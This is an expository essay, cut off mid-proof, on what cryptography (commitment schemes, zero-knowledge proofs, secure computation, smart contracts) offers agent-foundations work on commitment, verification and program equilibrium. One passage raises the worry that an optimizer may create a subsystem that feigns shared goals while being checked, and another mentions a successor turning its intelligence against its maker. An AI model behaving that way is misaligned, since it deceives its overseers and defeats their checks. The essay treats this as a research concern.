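# What cryptography can and cannot contribute to agent foundations: commitment, verification and trust between agents

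## Commitment, proof and trust in cryptography and in the theory of agents

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are, how they should reason and decide, and when they can rely on one another. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher in the field, told Will Petillo in an interview that she uses "agent" for any system, including humans and possible aliens, that has goals, learns a model of the world and uses that model to plan over the long term. Cryptography is the study of how parties who do not trust each other can exchange messages, keep secrets and compute together. It precisely defines commitment, proof and how far one party must trust another, and theories of agents use all three words.

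Cryptographers and theorists of agents often use the words "commitment", "proof" and "trust" differently. A commitment fixes a piece of data in cryptography, but future conduct in game theory. A proof in cryptography is often an exchange of messages that leaves a small chance of error, while in much of agent foundations it is a derivation in formal logic. Cryptographers try to reduce the trust a party needs, whereas theorists of agents often ask when it is reasonable to trust something more capable than oneself.

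### Fixing a value: the coin toss by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined Alice and Bob, who are newly divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tosses the coin, Bob cannot check her report of how it landed.

A commitment scheme, a protocol that fixes a value now and reveals it later, solves the problem. In the version now common, Alice picks a random bit b and a long random string r, and sends Bob c = H(b, r). H is a hash function. It turns any input into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Bob guesses b. Alice then opens the commitment by sending b and r, and Bob recomputes the hash to check that it matches c. He wins if his guess was right. In *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023), Bob instead sends a random bit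 of his own, and the result is the exclusive-or of the two bits. This is equivalent because the exclusive-or is 0 exactly when the bits agree.

The scheme has to be hiding, meaning that c gives Bob no usable information about b. Otherwise Bob could learn the bit from c and guess right every time. Alice needs r because if she hashed the bit alone, Bob could hash 0 and 1 himself and compare the results with c. The scheme also has to be binding, meaning that Alice cannot open c to any bit except the one she put in. Otherwise she could wait for Bob's guess and open c to the opposite bit.

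Rotem's formal definitions turn each property into a game against an adversary. In the hiding game the adversary picks two messages, receives a commitment to one of them at random, and has to say which one it is. In the binding game the adversary has to produce a single commitment with valid openings to two different messages. For every efficient adversary, the scheme must satisfy

Pr[win the hiding game] ≤ 1/2 + ν(λ) and Pr[win the binding game] ≤ ν(λ),

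where λ is the security parameter, here the length of r in bits, and ν is a negligible function, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in λ. For the hash scheme the bounds are concrete if one treats H as a truly random function with outputs of λ bits. An adversary who evaluates H at most q times gains no more than q/(2^λ − q) over blind guessing in the hiding game, and wins the binding game with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. With λ = 256 and q = 2^80, that is roughly 2^−176 and 2^−96.

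Real hash functions are not random functions, and Rotem warns that some contrived schemes are secure when the hash is modelled as a random function but insecure with every real hash. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* gives a practical scheme whose proof assumes only that collisions are infeasible to find.

No scheme can have both properties against adversaries with unlimited computing power. If Bob cannot tell which bit c contains even with unlimited computing power, then c must have valid openings to both 0 and 1, and an equally powerful Alice could find either. At least one of the properties must therefore rest on a computational assumption. In Blum's own protocol, which uses no hash, that property is binding. Bob publishes a number n, the product of two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice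 picks x at random and sends x² modulo n. Every such square has four roots, and an easily computed quantity called the Jacobi symbol is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's x.

If n = 21, which is far too small for real use, the square 4 has the roots 2, 5, 16 and 19. The symbol is +1 for 5 and 16, and −1 for 2 and 19. Even if Bob knows all four roots, he cannot tell which one Alice started from. Alice could cheat only if she knew a root from each pair, and two such roots would give her the factors of n: 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7. So she is bound as long as she cannot factor n.

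### Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. The holder signs with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature. Blum requires the parties to sign most of their messages, so that whoever catches the other cheating can show it to a judge.

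A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One step in Blum's protocol works in a similar way. Alice wants to be sure that squares modulo Bob's n have roots of both symbols, because with a badly chosen n the square would reveal her symbol. Bob sends her 80 squares. For each one she picks a symbol at random, and he must send a root with that symbol. If n were faulty, all the roots of any one square would share a symbol, and Bob would be able to meet all 80 requests with probability 1/2^80. Alice sees only one root of each square, which doesn't help her factor n. She learns only that n has the property the coin toss needs. Blum points out that she has not established that n has only two prime factors.

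Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a processor that keeps a program's memory private from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement of which program it is running, which is called remote attestation. Typically, the chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. A remote party then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected. The guarantee depends on the manufacturer's honesty and the chip's resistance to tampering, as well as on the security of the signature scheme.

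Cryptographers prove these tools secure only against an adversary model, a stated list of what an attacker can see, do and compute. Blum, for example, assumes that for all but a negligible fraction of products of two 80-digit primes, nobody can factor the product within five years, even with 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers working in parallel. He also assumes that both parties have true random number generators and that their signatures are sound. He bars either party from going to court more than five years after the publication of n, because Bob cannot expect his primes to stay hidden longer than that. The proof does not cover attacks outside the model, so such an attack can succeed even though the theorem is true.

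### Fixing an act: the prisoner's dilemma

The other meaning of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, so he would not believe a refusal to go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. His refusal is no longer a bluff, and he only has to show the seller the bet.

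This is a strategic commitment, a move that visibly limits an agent's own later choices. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins requires that the other side be able to observe the move and that the agent be unable to reverse it. Schelling noticed that the second requirement can easily fail, because the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a commitment could help agents cooperate. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

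| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way. The same is true for Bob, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Suppose Alice promises beforehand to cooperate. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, and Bob knows it. She would make the same promise if she meant to defect, since it has no downside for her and might persuade him to cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that better communication cannot help the players, because they already know everything about the game.

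An unconditional commitment to cooperate would make Alice worse off, because Bob would choose between 3 and 5, take the 5, and leave her with 0. A conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if Bob does would work. Bob would then choose between 3 and 1, so he would cooperate out of self-interest. The commitment must be binding, because Alice would still prefer the 5 once Bob has cooperated. It must also be visible to Bob, or it won't change his choice. And something must make Alice's act depend on Bob's, which is difficult in a game where neither sees the other move. Dafoe and colleagues remark that conditional commitments are much harder for a single party to construct than unconditional ones.

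A commitment device is anything that enforces a strategic commitment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as examples, and proposes similar devices for artificial agents. Threats need the same backing as promises. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a threat as a declaration that one will do, in some contingency, what one would then plainly prefer not to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it also enables extortion and brinkmanship. Commitment can also misfire without malice. In the 1956 essay, two bargainers who negotiate by letter can each sign an irrevocable offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible.

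### What each kind of commitment leaves open

A commitment scheme ties a party to a value it has already chosen, whereas a strategic commitment ties it to an act it has yet to perform. Suppose that before playing a prisoner's dilemma, Alice sends Bob a hash of the word "cooperate" combined with a random string, and she reveals the word and the string after they have both moved. Bob can then be certain that she chose the word before they played, but she may still have defected, because the hash doesn't constrain her move.

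A cryptographic commitment scheme is useful because Bob cannot read the value until Alice opens it, whereas a strategic commitment has no effect on what Bob does unless he can read it.

The two kinds of commitment can coincide when the rules of a game count the opened value as the move, as in the coin toss or a sealed-bid auction. Binding then prevents Alice from changing her move, but she can still refuse to open the commitment. Blum considers a case in a footnote where Alice receives Bob's guesses, dislikes the result, and claims that he never sent them. Bob has no mathematical way to make her continue. Blum's remedy is a judge who subpoenas the signed messages and enforces completion of the protocol. He wanted a procedure so exact that the judge could be a computer, but the commitment scheme and the signatures still supply only evidence. The court is the commitment device because it has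 the power to make Alice comply.

### Agents inside the world they act on

So far Alice and Bob have been people with private thoughts, at either end of a telephone line. Theories of rational choice have mostly modelled agents similarly, as sealed off from the world except for one channel that brings observations in and another that sends actions out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

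The leading formal model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no computer could run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how the model fails when the world contains a second AIXI. The second AIXI is part of the first one's environment, and an environment that contains an AIXI lies outside the class of computable environments that AIXI considers. Theorems that assume the true environment is in that class therefore no longer apply.

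Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent. She is part of the world she is trying to influence, so others can read, copy, predict or alter her. They give four properties of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than the environment it has to model, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts like those of its surroundings. These properties are related. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, and if a copy running the same source code faces the same choice, it is unclear whether she is deciding for one body or for two.

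An agent that can reason about its own program can get even a simple choice wrong. In the "five-and-ten" problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for formal proofs of what each action would bring. If it proves that $5 brings more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So the agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

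This is "proof" in the logician's sense, with no verifier to convince and no probability of error, and the agent goes wrong by relying on a valid derivation. The parties in a cryptographic protocol usually don't have this problem. Blum's Alice has her own source of randomness and an x that Bob cannot see, so she is more like Alexei than Emmy.

### Three things to know about another agent

An agent that has to rely on another may want to know which program the other agent is, what it will do, or what it aims at. People ordinarily talk of "verifying" or "trusting" an agent without distinguishing these three things.

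Identifying which program an agent is running is the problem closest to what cryptography already handles. Remote attestation does this directly by comparing one hash with another, and it works equally well whether or not anyone understands the program.

An agent's program and inputs together determine what it will do in principle, but the inputs may lie in the future, and working out the behaviour may take as much effort as running the program. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice needs to know whether Bob will cooperate if she does, but she doesn't need to know his reasons. Work on program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the others, tries to infer a program's behaviour from its text.

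An agent's aims are harder to show, even when it has nothing to hide. Schelling takes an example from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with numbers of his own. A seller will accept anything above 10 for a house, one buyer would pay up to 15, and another would pay up to 25. The second buyer might pay the first up to 5 to stay out of the market. But the first buyer cannot convincingly show that he values the house at 15, and speculators with no interest in it could claim the same. Schelling adds that someone in this position could demonstrate an obligation to buy at a certain price, but not a wish to buy. Demski and Garrabrant worry that an agent searching for good plans may unintentionally create a subsystem with goals of its own. Such a subsystem has an incentive to look as though it shares the agent's goals, so its good behavior while someone is checking is weak evidence of what it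 wants.

Aims matter most when one agent hands power to another. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and wants it never to use that intelligence against its maker. The maker cannot list in advance everything the successor should do, because it built the successor to think of better things. Trust here means relying on judgement that the maker cannot check step by step. Related work on tiling concerns which designs an agent would choose to keep in itself and in its successors.

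People disagree about how much cryptography can contribute to the theory of agents. Some think it supplies the commitment and verification that theories of cooperation assume. Dafoe and colleagues lean this way when they list cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware among the means of delegating commitments to machines. Kosoy instead looks to cryptography for an example of how to build a theory, with precise definitions and with conjectures that have strong evidence behind them even where proofs are missing. Sceptics accept that the two fields overlap but think the overlap is too small for cryptography to contribute much. Others hold that trust between agents is a different problem from those cryptography addresses, because it depends on an agent's aims and judgement.

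## Protocols that do the work of a trusted third party

Two agents who distrust each other can often do better if they both trust a third party. Cryptographers have proved that in many cases the two can get the same help by exchanging messages directly with each other. These theorems are the oldest and strongest support for the view that cryptography supplies what theories of cooperation assume.

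### A mediator for the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or to dare the other to swerve. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, use these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

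Alice should dare if Bob swerves, and swerve if Bob dares. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In two of them, one player dares and gets 7 while the other swerves and gets 2. In the third, each player swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 on average, or about 4.67, and daring earns the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither player has a reason to change. They crash one time in nine.

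Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. If Alice hears "swerve", Bob is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "dare". She gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by daring. If she hears "dare", she knows that Bob heard "swerve", so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. The same is true for Bob, so neither gains by disobeying, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. The economist Robert Aumann named such a plan a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint moves where no player gains by departing from their own recommendation after hearing it. A mediator who recommends mutual swerving half the time, and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, raises the average to 5.25.

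The recommendations have to be private. If both players saw the whole draw, then whenever it was for both to swerve, each would dare, knowing that the other was about to swerve. A public coin toss, such as Blum's, can at best choose between the two lopsided equilibria, which gives each player 4.5 on average, less than they get without any help.

A mediator of this kind does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because Alice would ignore any recommendation to cooperate. It can only coordinate players who already have a reason to follow its recommendations, and the same is true of a protocol that perfectly replaces it.

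### Replacing the mediator with messages

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) proved that two players can do without the mediator if they can talk before the game and have limited computing power. Economists call this "cheap talk", because it doesn't affect the payoffs and isn't binding. For every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the game with talk has a pair of efficient strategies that gives the same payoffs. Dodis and colleagues call this pair a computational Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient strategy.

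The limit on computing power is essential. Imre Bárány had shown that two players with unlimited computing power can reach only averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs by talking. In chicken, no such average gives both players 5. His method of removing the mediator needed at least four players.

The protocol starts from a public list of the mediator's options, with Alice's move first in each pair: (swerve, swerve), (swerve, dare) and (dare, swerve). Alice holds the decryption key for an encryption scheme in which anyone can turn a ciphertext into a fresh-looking encryption of the same message without knowing the message or the key.

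1. Alice shuffles the pairs, encrypts the two halves of each pair separately, and sends the encrypted list to Bob. She adds a zero-knowledge proof that it is a shuffle of the agreed pairs.
2. Bob picks a pair at random. He refreshes the encryption of Alice's half and sends it back, with a proof that it came from her list.
3. Alice decrypts it and learns her move. Because Bob refreshed the ciphertext, she can't tell which pair he picked.
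4. Alice reveals Bob's half of every pair, along with the randomness she used to encrypt it. Bob checks the one he picked and reads off his move.

In the last step, Bob sees two swerves and a dare, which he already knew were on the list. If his own move is "swerve", it could have come from either of two pairs, so he doesn't know whether Alice will swerve or dare. Each player ends up knowing exactly what the mediator would have told them. Without the proofs, Alice could encrypt (dare, swerve) three times, or Bob could always send back an encryption of "swerve" and then dare.

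Alice learns her move before Bob learns his, so she might stop the protocol after hearing "swerve", which is worth only 4 to her on average. Bob would notice, but they would still have to play chicken, and cryptography cannot control what she does in the game. Dodis and colleagues therefore have Bob punish her with the strategy that minimizes her best possible payoff. In chicken he dares, and she can do no better than swerve for 2, so stopping lowers her average payoff from 4 to 2. The same threat works in every two-player game, because whatever a recommendation tells Alice about Bob's likely move, her best reply to it gives her at least as much as her best reply to a Bob who is trying to hurt her.

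The theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs, that they move simultaneously, and that neither can break the encryption. Hubáček and colleagues showed that the players need cryptographic assumptions. In a chicken game with larger payoffs (15, 15; 6, 21; 21, 6; 0, 0), a mediator can secure 14 for each player. Two computationally limited players can match this by talking to each other only if oblivious transfer is possible. In one version of oblivious transfer, Alice sends a bit that reaches Bob half the time, and she doesn't learn whether it arrived. Secure hardware could run the mediator's program instead, if both players trusted the manufacturer.

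### Real protocols and ideal trusted parties

The mediator's job is one case of secure multiparty computation, in which a group computes a function of their private inputs and learns nothing except the result. Andrew Yao's original example was two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their wealth. In the standard construction, by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, the participants evaluate the function as a circuit. They split every intermediate value into shares, so that nobody sees it whole, and combine the shares only at the end.

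*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) explains how cryptographers define security for such protocols. The definition uses an imagined ideal world in which everyone sends their input to an incorruptible party, who computes the function and returns the results. A protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary in the real world, some efficient adversary in the ideal world produces nearly the same outcome. The outcome includes what the adversary sees and what the honest participants output, and two outcomes are nearly the same if no efficient test can tell them apart.

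Dodis and colleagues apply this definition of security to game theory. If Alice could earn noticeably more by cheating in the protocol than by cheating in the ideal world, her payoff would be a test that distinguishes the two. So they only need to check that she gains nothing by cheating in the ideal world, where she can only disobey the mediator or stop it before Bob hears his move.

A protocol that replaces a trusted third party would let agents act on private information without disclosing it. A buyer and a seller, for example, could learn only whether any price suits them both. But even a trusted party works with whatever inputs it receives, true or false. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) gives the example of a group that wants the exclusive-or of its members' private bits. If one member lies about her bit, everyone gets the wrong answer,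 but she can flip it to get the right one, so she alone knows the truth. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz had already worked out for which functions with yes-or-no values honesty is an equilibrium when a trusted party does the computing. A perfect protocol would therefore not help Schelling's buyer, who could not prove how much he valued the house.

### The party who leaves early

When most participants are honest and can broadcast messages to everyone, they can guarantee that all of them get the result. Two parties cannot guarantee this in general, so cryptographers usually use a weaker ideal world, in which the adversary sees its result first and decides whether the other party gets one.

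*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) gives a lower bound on how much a dishonest party can bias a two-party coin toss. The bound assumes that an honest party must output a bit even if the other stops responding. If the protocol has r rounds and two honest parties always agree, one party can always shift the probability of some result away from 1/2 by at least 1/(8r + 2). This minimum is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.12 for 100.

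In the proof, each party has a fallback bit at every point, which it will output if the other stops responding. The two bits are independent before the first message and equal by the end, so at some step one party's bit must contain information about the result that the other's does not. Suppose Alice wants the result to be 1. At that step she computes her fallback bit. If it is 1, she sends one more message and then quits, and if it is 0, she quits at once. Cleve lists 4r + 1 cheating strategies of this kind for the two parties and shows that their average bias is at least the bound, so at least one strategy must achieve it.

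Better encryption is no defence, because the cheater runs the honest program and only chooses when to stop. Moran and colleagues came close to the bound with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c, assuming that oblivious transfer is possible. Earlier protocols took the majority of many tosses and had a bias of order 1/√r.

Cleve's theorem applies to agents of any ability, as long as they have only a message channel and one of them can quit. They can still toss a nearly fair coin, because they can make the bias as small as they like by adding rounds. They can also avoid the problem by penalizing whoever quits. Blum relied on a court for this, and Dodis and colleagues rely on the game that follows the protocol.

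### Why rational heirs keep their shares

Cleve considered a party who wants to do damage, whereas Halpern and Teague asked whether a protocol would work if everyone were merely selfish. Their test case was secret sharing. In Adi Shamir's scheme, a dealer chooses a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret number and gives each person one other point on the curve. If the polynomial has degree m − 1, any m people can reconstruct the secret, and fewer than m learn nothing about it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates this with heirs whose benefactor has hidden a pot of gold and divided the location among them.

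Suppose three heirs each hold a share, need all three shares to learn the location, and are supposed to announce them simultaneously. Each heir wants above all to learn the location, and then wants as few of the others as possible to learn it. Alice will learn the location if both of the others announce their shares and won't if either keeps quiet, whatever she does. Announcing her share can only help the others, so she keeps quiet, and they do the same for the same reason.

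More rounds don't help if everyone knows a limit on their number. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in the last round, so nobody gains by cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning leads rational players to defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Halpern and Teague proved that it also rules out multiparty computation with a known limit on its length, and every standard protocol they found had such a limit.

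Their remedy makes the decisive round unpredictable. Each heir secretly tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. By exchanging masked bits, the heirs learn only whether the total number of heads is odd. An heir announces a share only if the total is odd and their own coin shows heads. So either all three announce, or one does, or nobody does. The rule prevents exactly two from announcing, which would let the third heir learn the location and leave. If the location is still unknown and nobody has cheated, the dealer issues new shares and they try again. If they detect cheating, they stop for good.

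When it is Alice's turn to announce, the other two coins are either both heads or both tails. If she keeps quiet, she gets the gold to herself in the first case. In the second, the others catch her and nobody ever finds it. The probability of the first case is

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

Suppose finding the gold alone is worth 5 to her, sharing the knowledge with everyone is worth 3, and nobody finding it is worth 1. With α = 0.4, keeping quiet gives her a probability of about 0.31 of finding the gold alone, so it is worth about 2.2 on average. Honesty is worth 3, since everyone eventually learns the location. The expected length is 5/α³ rounds, or about 78. If finding the gold alone were worth 21, α would have to be below 1/4, and the expected length would exceed 320 rounds. Whoever sets α therefore needs a rough idea of how tempted each heir is to keep quiet. The protocol also needs messages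 to arrive on time, and Halpern and Teague conjecture that no similar protocol works without that.

How far the impossibility result applies to other agents depends on what counts as rational. The theorem shows that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can be a Nash equilibrium that survives repeatedly deleting every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Other Nash equilibria can exist. If any two of three shares were enough, all three heirs announcing would be a Nash equilibrium, because no single heir could change the outcome. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), which analyses this protocol again, leaves out the deletion condition when it summarises the result. Halpern and Teague add that the impossibility disappears under some other standard refinements of Nash equilibrium.

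They also proved that their notion of rationality rules out any solution for two people who each hold one of two necessary shares, even with no limit on the number of rounds. This matters because theories of cooperation often start with two agents. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) point out in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* that the two can come close by releasing their halves of a secret gradually, so that whoever quits has only a slight advantage in guessing the rest. Agents who ignore small gains could therefore still make the exchange.

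### Threats that nobody would carry out

The protocol for chicken depends on Bob's threat to punish Alice if she stops. He would gladly carry it out, because Alice will swerve once she expects him to dare, and he will get 7. In other games the harshest punishment hurts the punisher too, so Alice may stop, believing that Bob won't carry out his threat. Game theorists call such a threat empty. Nash equilibrium allows empty threats because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating while the other's strategy stays fixed.

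The usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires every player's strategy to be optimal at every point the game could reach. Gradwohl and colleagues show why this is too strict for cryptographic protocols. Suppose Alice picks x and sends f(x), where f is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and Bob wins if he names x. Bob can do little better than guess. But for any particular message, there is a trivial program that prints the right x. Subgame perfection would therefore require Bob to name the right x after every message, which no efficient program can do. Gradwohl and colleagues instead count a threat as empty only if the other player could profit by ignoring it and no empty threats follow. Their protocol avoids such threats, but it reaches only averages of Nash equilibria, so in chicken it cannot give both players a payoff of 5.

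Hubáček and colleagues found exactly which correlated equilibria two players can reach by talking without empty threats. Every recommendation must be worth at least as much to the player who receives it as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition, because the recommendations are worth 4 and 7 and the worst Nash equilibrium is worth 2. But they also constructed games, with four or more moves for each player, that violate it. Each of these games has a single Nash equilibrium, which pays both players less than the mediator's plan does on average but pays one of them more than that player's worst recommendation. A credible punishment must itself be an equilibrium, so the only one available would leave that player better off than following the worst recommendation. Dodis and colleagues had stated that their theorem extends to subgame perfection for every "interesting"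 payoff. The later result means that "interesting" cannot include every payoff that both players would prefer to a Nash equilibrium.

Even if both players learn their recommendations at the same moment, a player with a bad one can wait until the protocol is over and then send the other player a complete record of what it saw. The recommendation is then no longer private, so the players have to fall back on a Nash equilibrium, and the sender gets at least the payoff of its worst Nash equilibrium. Agents who can reveal their records to each other may therefore be unable to keep to a plan that they both preferred at the outset.

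These limits apply to agents who can only exchange messages. If Bob could bind himself in advance to punish Alice, his threat would no longer be empty. In these games, cryptography can replace the mediator only if the players can already make such commitments, because the protocol doesn't supply them.

### Deposits and disclosure rules

Pablo Azar's recent *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, connects these protocols more directly with strategic commitment. In it, a sender commits to a rule for disclosing information before learning the facts. The rule may involve chance, such as reporting bad news only some of the time. Even if the receiver can check every report, the sender can look at what the rule produced and suppress a report it dislikes. Azar considers a system that gives the receiver the report and a certificate that the sender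 followed the rule, while the sender never learns which report came out. The sender might still refuse to take part, but it cannot base that refusal on the report. Azar proves that building such a system takes the same cryptographic power as secure two-party computation. Cryptography can bind the sender here because applying the disclosure rule is a computation.

*On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) uses money to bind players whose moves are not computations, such as driving a car or keeping a bargain. A smart contract is a public program on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. Each player deposits money, and the contract publicly announces a pair of moves. After the game, each player tells the contract whether all went well, and each gets their deposit back only if the other confirms that it did. Bob's answer doesn't affect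 his own deposit, so he loses no money by punishing Alice if she departed from the plan.

The announced moves need only be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other pair of moves would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In chicken, the contract can announce that both should swerve, which gives each player 6, more than any mediator could secure for both. A deposit of 2 is enough by Hubáček and Yeo's formula, because daring would gain a player only 1. For the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives a deposit of 3, which makes cooperation an equilibrium.

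The deposits also give each player a way to extort the other. Bob could set up a second contract that binds him to withhold his confirmation unless Alice pays him. Hubáček and Yeo show that a single game is safe from such extortion if the announced moves pay both players equally. However, they assume that players cannot hide their identities and that a court can penalise the extortionist.

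## Agents that can read each other's programs

In Hubáček and Yeo's scheme, the players make their own moves and lose a deposit if they break the agreement. Each player could instead submit a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs its player's move. If Alice submits program a and Bob submits program b, her move is a(b) and his is b(a). A program that runs forever has to count as some move, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests "defect".

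Alice can make the conditional commitment she needs in the prisoner's dilemma because her program can read the program that will produce Bob's move.

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces his main example to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

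### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It can make this comparison because a standard trick lets a program reproduce its own text. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, they get 3 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects, so she gets at most 1. The same is true for Bob, so neither gains by switching.

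Programs like this can also enforce unequal agreements. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, describes one in which Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates only 60% of the time. Alice gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and Bob gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Alice would prefer 3, but Bob's program defects against anything except the agreed text, so any other program would earn her at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure if the other tried to minimize their payoff. In this game that is 1, so Bob could cooperate as little as a third of the time. The players still have to settle on one of these agreements.

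The players also have to agree on the exact text. Two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra space or says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" instead of the original wording. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write longer programs independently will almost never produce the same one. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable partners, but object that somebody then has to do all the reasoning about whom to trust before the program runs.

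Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's text for a particular word. As he remembered it, the winning program contained the words that others were searching for, but defected.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which responds to what the other program does rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also express statements about programs. As long as everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

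It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that they might both search forever. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Write □P for "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Then:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P.

A sound system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove the statement S, even though one would expect whatever is provable to be true. Suppose, for example, that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is false. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, and so would be unsound. This limit is also an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust a successor's proofs.

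The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe.
2. L and the statement that L is provable together imply P. Both are provable, so P is provable too.
3. By the condition of the theorem, if P is provable then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
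4. Step 3 is exactly what L states, so it amounts to a proof of L. Since L is provable, P follows.

Now let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and let B be the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. The definition of FairBot gives

□B → A and □A → B.

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. Therefore

□(A and B) → (A and B).

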